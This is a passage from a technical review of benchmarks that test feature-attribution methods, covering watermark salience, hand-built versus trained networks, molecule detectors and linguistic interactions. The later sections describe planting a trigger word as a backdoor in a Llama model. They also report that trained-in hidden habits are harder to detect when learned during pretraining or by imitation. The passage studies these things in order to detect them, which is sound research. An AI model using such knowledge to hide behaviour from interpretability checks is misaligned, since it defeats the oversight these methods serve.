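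The edge filter also succeeds partly because the design smooths the background much more heavily than the shapes, so the shapes have almost the only sharp edges in the picture. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes in particular stand out more than objects in realistic images do.

### Watermarks and brightness

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) examines whether attribution methods respond mainly to whatever stands out. Earlier researchers had used LRP to discover that a classifier of horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark. That success might have depended on the watermark's visibility as much as on the classifier's use of it.

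To separate the two, Clark and colleagues used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs to make three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each set, one for each combination of five random splits of the data and five starting points, and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100.

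| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data performed worse when the watermark stopped predicting the label, which shows that they used it. Attribution methods should therefore assign more importance to the watermark in these networks than in those trained on balanced data.

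Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, this ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whatever the training data. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%, although the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction.

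Brightness seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant brightest and 1 darkest, LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines, gave watermarked areas less credit. Integrated Gradients also gave them less credit for two of the three training sets. The pictures looked identical, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. A second study changed the lightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more credit in brighter pictures, again regardless of training.

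Clark and colleagues conclude that salience drives attribution largely independently of the model. The experiment strongly supports a narrower claim, that a bright patch on one of these maps is almost no evidence that the network learned a shortcut. Independence from the model is harder to establish, because a watermark can affect a network that never learned to associate it with a class. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so some of the attribution to watermarks in those networks was probably correct.

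Taking absolute values also counts positive and negative scores that cancel as high importance, even if the watermark's net effect on the output is zero. Reversing the encoding changes a baseline of zero, the usual default, from black to white. This matters for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline, and a bright watermark is far from black but close to white. Comparing the watermark's signed attribution with the change in output when the watermark is removed would show how much of that attribution reflects the network's use of the watermark.

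## The same tests on built and trained models

Lee and colleagues compared how well attribution methods do on hand-built and trained networks, using their benchmark XAI-Units, which pairs each hand-built network with networks trained on the same data. If the methods responded only to the rule a network follows, and not to its weights, they would do equally well on a hand-built network and a trained one that had learned the same task.

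Most of the tests have ten inputs, with 2,600 training examples and 1,000 test points. The trained networks have three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, and Lee and colleagues ran every test five times with different random starting weights. Five of the tests matter most here:

- Interaction: a binary input c decides which of two weights applies to a continuous input x.
- Conflict: setting c to 1 cancels the effect of x. This test has ten extra inputs to do the cancelling.
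- Unused inputs: some inputs of a classifier add the same amount to the score of every class, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged.
- AND and OR: inputs and outputs are 1 for true and −1 for false.

In the table, the number before each arrow is the error on the hand-built network, and the number after it is the average error on the trained ones. For unused inputs, the error is the mean squared credit they receive. For the other tests, it is the mean squared difference from an answer key.

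| Method | Interaction | Conflict | Unused inputs | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 → 0.084 | 0.175 → 0.060 | 0.000 → 0.006 | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 → 0.089 | 0.175 → 0.061 | 62.915 → 0.002 | 0.000 → 0.045 | 0.000 → 0.033 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.000 → 0.124 | 0.175 → 0.108 | 0.000 → 0.005 | 0.094 → 0.066 | 3.287 → 0.066 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 → 0.074 | 0.055 → 0.068 | 0.000 → 0.001 | 0.010 → 0.045 | 0.010 → 0.034 |
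| KernelSHAP | 0.128 → 0.131 | 0.470 → 0.574 | 0.000 → 0.007 | 0.355 → 0.187 | 0.352 → 0.180 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.179 → 0.253 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.064 → 0.072 | 0.064 → 0.063 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.090 → 0.093 | 0.092 → 0.113 | 0.000 → 0.001 | 0.058 → 0.076 | 0.059 → 0.068 |
| Network's own prediction error | 0 → 0.032 | 0 → 0.160 | 0% → 5.6% wrong | 0 → 0.001 | 0 → 0.002 |

On a sixth test, a plain weighted sum, no method's error exceeded 0.006 on either kind of network. Lee and colleagues expected higher errors on the trained networks because these had not learned the rules perfectly. Errors were usually higher, but several were lower, and some methods changed rank.

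### Dividing the interaction effect

On the interaction test, Integrated Gradients has no error on the hand-built network and an error of 0.084 on the trained ones. Shapley sampling, which estimates the Shapley value from a sample of random orders, has an error of 0.073 on the hand-built network and 0.074 on the trained ones. Integrated Gradients clearly does worse on the trained networks than on the hand-built one. Its error there is also 0.010 higher than Shapley sampling's, but this is weak evidence that it is the worse method, since both errors had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across the five trials.

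The answer key explains much of the difference. Suppose x has a weight of 1 when c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, with a zero baseline, the output is 3. Input x has an effect of 1 by itself, c has none, and the pair has an interaction effect of 2. The Shapley value splits the interaction effect equally, so x gets 2 in total and c gets 1.

The key gives 3 to x and 0 to c, because Lee and colleagues define it by switching c to its actual value first and x second. Switching x first would give 1 to x and 2 to c. All three answers are complete and free of leakage. Since Integrated Gradients matches the key exactly on the hand-built network, 0.073 is also the distance between Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling there. If the key were the exact Shapley value, Integrated Gradients would have an error of about 0.07 and Shapley sampling almost none.

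For the conflict test, the key uses the opposite order. If x adds 1 to the output and c cancels it, switching x first gives 1 to x and −1 to c. The Shapley value gives ½ and −½, so each score differs from the key by ½. Lee and colleagues report that gradient-based methods give both inputs zero on the hand-built network, so each of those scores differs from the key by 1. The squared error of the Shapley value should therefore be a quarter of that of the gradient-based methods, or 0.044. The reported error of Shapley sampling is 0.055, so most of that error, too, comes from the difference in definition.

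The answer key for a test of "pertinent negatives" has a more basic problem. Lee and colleagues say that a method should ideally give a nonzero score to an input whose value of zero is important, such as a heart rate of zero in a diagnosis. But their baseline is also zero, so their answer key gives that input a score of zero.

A mismatch between a method and its answer key can look like a failure of the method in trained networks too. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attributions of connections, not inputs, in trained models of a fly's visual system. The answer key came from altering each connection separately and recording the effect. When the key was made by replacing each connection's signal with an average, edge attribution patching designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the key, while a version designed for setting connections to zero had a correlation of only 0.126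 on the same networks.

### Between 0 and 1

The key does not explain why Integrated Gradients changed between the two kinds of network while Shapley sampling hardly did. Shapley sampling only runs a network with each input at its actual value or its baseline. Integrated Gradients also depends on what the network does in between, where c is 0.5, for example, although no such value occurs in the data. Two functions show how much this can matter:

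g(x, c) = x + 2xc

h(x, c) = 3x − ReLU(2x − 100c)

For x between 0 and 50, g and h agree whenever c is 0 or 1. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the weight of x in g rises gradually from 1 to 3, so Integrated Gradients gives 2 to x and 1 to c, the same as the Shapley value. In h, the ReLU is off along the whole line, so the weight of x stays at 3. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 3 to x and 0 to c, which matches the key for the interaction test.

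The designs in XAI-Units include some connections with extreme weights, like the 100 in h, which is probably why Integrated Gradients scored perfectly. Ordinary training is more likely to produce a gradual change like the one in g. On the trained networks, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling indeed have similar errors, at 0.084 and 0.074 for interactions and 0.060 and 0.068 for conflicts.

The gradual change improves the gradient-based methods on conflicts. In the hand-built network, the cancelling input switches off the hidden neurons that carry the effect of x, so their slopes are zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons and that fewer slopes are zero. They did not test this, for example by counting the inactive neurons, but it is consistent with a function such as x(1 − c), for which Integrated Gradients gives ½ and −½ at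 (1, 1). Two methods can have similar errors without giving similar scores, so comparing the two methods' scores input by input on one trained network would be a better check.

This problem can also arise between two hand-built networks. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 networks that each detect a particular fragment of a molecule. In tests on millions of real molecules, the networks made no mistakes. Each network comes in two versions that differ in the last step, which combines the evidence from all the atoms. One version takes the maximum, and the other uses a formula that levels off at 1 once the network has found the fragment.

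Integrated Gradients did much better with the second version. For 11 of the 14 fragments, it ranked every atom of the fragment above every other atom in every molecule tested, compared with one fragment when the last step was a maximum. Gradient×Input did far worse with the second version, because the slope is zero where the formula levels off.

For one fragment, Matuszek and colleagues then added redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. The predictions for real molecules stayed the same, but Integrated Gradients spread credit to atoms outside the fragment. As with Hao's three counter networks, the original and modified functions differ only on the fractional inputs along the path. Matuszek and colleagues traced the false credit to brief positive slopes on that path, and say it remains an open question how often this happens in trained networks.

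### Rules learned imperfectly

Some of the attribution error measured on a trained network may arise because the network learned imperfectly. Lee and colleagues' trained networks did make errors, especially on conflicts. But the error of Shapley sampling, which uses only a model's outputs, was just 0.001 higher on trained models than on built ones for interactions, and 0.013 higher for conflicts. Imperfect learning therefore probably explains little of the much larger change in Integrated Gradients' error on interactions.

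Shapley sampling and Integrated Gradients both got worse on AND and OR, which suggests that the networks' outputs were the cause. AND of ten inputs is true in only one of the 1,024 possible rows. A network that always answered "false" would have a prediction error of 0.004, and the trained networks' average error was 0.001. But the key explains a "false" answer by comparing its row with the one in which every input is true. If the network has not learned that row, its output barely changes between the two, and a correct attribution of the network gives every input a score near zero.

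The key instead divides the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from the baseline. If all rows are equally common, scoring every input zero would give an error of about 0.09. The trained networks' errors of 0.045 for AND and 0.034 for OR could occur if some of the five networks missed the rare row, or if most only partly learned it. Random training data would contain that row only two or three times. Lee and colleagues could test this explanation by calculating the key from each trained network's outputs instead of from the planted rule.

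Gradient×Input's error changed most on OR, falling from 3.287 on the built model to 0.066 on the trained networks. The first error means that a typical score was wrong by about 1.8, although the output can change by only 2. The large error comes from the built model's particular weights, not from OR itself. With the one-ReLU version of OR described earlier, nearly every score would be zero and the error would be about 0.09. The trained networks' error of 0.066 is only slightly lower than the error from giving every input a score of zero.

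### Too few samples

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity. KernelSHAP switches random sets of inputs to their baseline values, records the outputs, and fits a weighted linear model to them. With the right weights and all the subsets included (only 1,024 for ten inputs), the fit returns the exact Shapley values for any function. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's poor results to fitting a linear model to non-linear functions, which therefore cannot be the full explanation.

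For AND and OR, the key equals the exact Shapley value, because all the inputs that differ from the baseline play the same role and both divide the change equally among them. Any error on the hand-built network must therefore come from the sampling approximation. That error is 0.010 for Shapley sampling and about 0.35 for KernelSHAP, and KernelSHAP's is nearly four times the error from giving every input zero.

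KernelSHAP's error fell by about half on the trained networks, but this may be because some of them gave nearly the same output for every row. Random sampling introduces less error when outputs vary less, so the drop does not mean that KernelSHAP suits trained networks better.

### An error in widely used software

The test of unused inputs needs no rule for dividing credit. On the hand-built network, every method passed except DeepLIFT, whose error was 62.9. On the trained networks, DeepLIFT's error was 0.002, lower than that of Integrated Gradients, so testing only trained networks would have missed DeepLIFT's failure.

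Lee and colleagues traced the failure to Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. DeepLIFT's designers recommend attributing the logits, which are a classifier's scores for the classes before the softmax, and then normalising by subtracting each input's average contribution across the classes. Captum normalised when the user asked for attributions of the probabilities, but not for attributions of the logits.

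A classifier with two inputs shows why the normalisation matters. Let the logits be

z₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂

z₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂

Input x₂ raises both logits equally, so it cannot affect the probabilities. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, it contributes 3 to each logit. Subtracting its average contribution over the two logits, which is also 3, leaves the correct value of zero for each. Input x₁ contributes 2 to one logit and −1 to the other, and subtracting the average of ½ leaves 1.5 and −1.5.

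On the hand-built classifier, the error was 0.991 when Lee and colleagues attributed the logits without normalising, and 0.000 when they followed the original recommendation. The 0.991 reflects a mistake only if someone reads the scores as an explanation of the probabilities, because each logit does depend on these inputs.

### A trigger word in a language model

Nobody can set the weights of a full language model by hand, so Lee and colleagues trained a known behaviour into one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle" and normally otherwise. They also trained a second version, which they call deterministic, much more aggressively.

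Both versions responded to the trigger every time in the evaluation. The ordinary version solved 50.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, about the same as the original model's 49.8%. The deterministic version solved 8.0%, so the aggressive training had damaged its other abilities.

The table shows roughly what share of the positive credit each method gave to the trigger word. A score of 1 means the trigger got all of it. The Shapley sampling scores come from 100 prompts and the others from 1,000.

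| Method | Ordinary version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Lee and colleagues point out that the order of the methods is the same for both versions. For the ordinary version, however, the standard deviations range from 0.056 to 0.138, so the differences between the methods are small compared with the variation between prompts.

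The low ablation score for the ordinary version casts doubt on the answer key. Ablation is another name for occlusion, and here it replaces tokens with blanks one at a time. Blanking the other tokens in the prompt must have changed the measured output far more, in total, than blanking the trigger's tokens did. The response may also have depended on other words, or the model may have split "Bumfuzzle" into several tokens and recognised the word with one of them missing, much as OR stays true when one of two true inputs changes. In either case, a method that gave all the credit to the trigger would not have described the effects of removing single tokens.

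In the deterministic version, removing a single token changed the response only when that token was the trigger. Shapley sampling's score of 0.669 suggests that other words affected the response once much of the prompt was blank, since the method would otherwise have given them zero attribution. Lee and colleagues attribute the Integrated Gradients result to the method's path, which runs through values that lie between two tokens and correspond to neither.

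Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show more systematically how much the training procedure can matter. They trained small language models to have three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. For each habit, they used seven training procedures and adjusted them until the models showed the habit about equally often. They then tried to discover the habit from the models' internal states with four techniques, none of which scores inputs.

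Success at detecting a habit varied widely between models that shared it, and the training procedure that made it easiest to detect differed between habits, techniques and base models. But Szablewski and colleagues found that habits were often harder to detect when the relevant examples had been mixed into the model's original training data instead of added afterwards. Habits were generally even harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model. Lee and colleagues planted their trigger by fine-tuning a finished model, so their results may not apply to habits acquired during a model's main training.

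### From one trained architecture to another

Results do not always transfer between trained networks either. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information about the label, three gradient-based methods assigned about 95% of the credit to the shape or the area just around it in a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels step by step. They assigned only about 70% to that area in a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly.

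The lower share may be correct. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more freely to distant parts of the picture, and if it uses the background, the attribution should give the background credit. They had no hand-built version of either classifier to check this against.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight trained architectures and finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. It uses the usual indirect tests, so some of the differences may come from the tests. One apparent improvement occurred because a measure reached its limit, not because the attributions were more accurate. Still, changing the architecture can be enough to alter a ranking, even when both networks have ordinary weights.

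### From brackets to English sentences

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) had already raised the question of transfer for methods that score pairs of inputs. They trained small LSTMs to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones in three artificial languages. In one, the first two symbols must be identical. Another consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and the third of palindromes. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and test data.

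Each language determines which symbols belong together, such as an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. Jumelet and Zuidema check whether a method gives these pairs the strongest interactions, using a measure called average relative rank. For a string of N symbols,

ARR = average over the true pairs (i, j) of R(i, j) / (N − 1)

Here R(i, j) is the rank of j when the method orders the symbols by the strength of their interaction with i, from 0 for the weakest to N − 1 for the strongest. In a string of four symbols, a partner with rank 3 contributes 1, and a partner with rank 2 contributes ⅔. Random scores average about 0.5.

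Because the measure uses only the order, it cannot detect incomplete credit or over-crediting. It can also give a high score to a method that does not isolate interactions. Group Ablation, for example, removes two inputs together and records the change in output, which includes what each input does alone. On the function 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂x₃, it would give the pair x₁ and x₄ a score of 5, even though the function does not use x₄.

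The other methods in the next table are designed to isolate interactions. The Shapley interaction index measures what a pair of inputs adds beyond its members' separate effects, averaged over different sets of other inputs present. The Shapley–Taylor index is a variant of it. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first. The last three columns give results for CoLA, an English task in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

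| Method | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, other bracket type | Brackets, independent replacement | CoLA, zero baseline | CoLA, padding token | CoLA, independent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
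| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 | 0.516 | – |

On the bracket language, the zero baseline gave the worst results for all four methods. Replacing a bracket with the other type, such as a round one with a square one, gave perfect or nearly perfect results for three of the methods. The choice of baseline also mattered for identical first symbols, where Group Ablation scored 1.00 with baselines drawn from well-formed strings and 0.53 with baselines drawn from corrupted ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 and 1.00 respectively.

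Jumelet and Zuidema made each corrupted bracket string by changing one bracket into a different one, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by counting, without working out which brackets belong together. Their argument that a network can reach 100% accuracy only by following the grammar is therefore not quite right for brackets.

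The perfect scores suggest that their network did more than count brackets. Changing both brackets of a true pair to the other type leaves the string well-formed, but changing an opening and a closing bracket from different pairs does not, even if both are round and the counts still balance. A network that only counted would treat these changes alike, so the true partner could not always rank first.

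### The Attribution Generalisation problem

For English, Jumelet and Zuidema fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with far more parameters than their LSTMs, on CoLA. The zero baseline was now the best choice for three of the four methods. Group Ablation with independent replacement scored 0.491, no better than chance, down from 0.938 on brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that a zero vector represents a missing word in RoBERTa better than it represents a missing symbol in their small networks.

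But CoLA has no certain answer key. The researchers used a parser, a program that analyses a sentence's grammar, to link each word to the word it depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for instance, "sugar" depends on "mixed". They assumed that a word should interact most strongly with the word it depends on. RoBERTa may recognise a bad sentence by other means, such as an odd combination of meanings, and its judgments are far from perfect. A single dependency tree also can't show every grammatical relation.

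A low score on CoLA may therefore mean that the method is wrong or that the model does not rely on these dependencies. The scores fell as sentences got longer, with a rank correlation of −0.38 for Group Ablation with the padding token. Jumelet and Zuidema find this unsurprising because a longer sentence has more words that could interact more strongly than the expected one. The scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with RoBERTa's prediction that a sentence was acceptable, which they take as a sign that the dependencies account for only part of what the model does.

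Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of carrying results from small, controlled models over to large ones the Attribution Generalisation problem. Their experiment does not settle whether the small tests failed to predict which methods work on RoBERTa, or predicted it correctly while the parser supplied the wrong answer key. They leave both possibilities open and warn against concluding that synthetic tasks cannot predict results on more complex ones.

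One way to close the gap gradually is to run the interaction tests on language models trained on artificial sentences from a known grammar, as Jumelet (2024) proposes in *Finding Structure in Language Models*. He derived a very large grammar from a collection of real text and used it to generate sentences that resemble English. Because the probability of every sentence is known, he could measure how closely a trained model approached the true distribution. The models came close, though a considerable difference remained, and the artificial sentences had lost some of the patterns of natural ones. Jumelet suggests varying the complexity of the grammar to see how the quality of the explanations changes as the models learn it less accurately.
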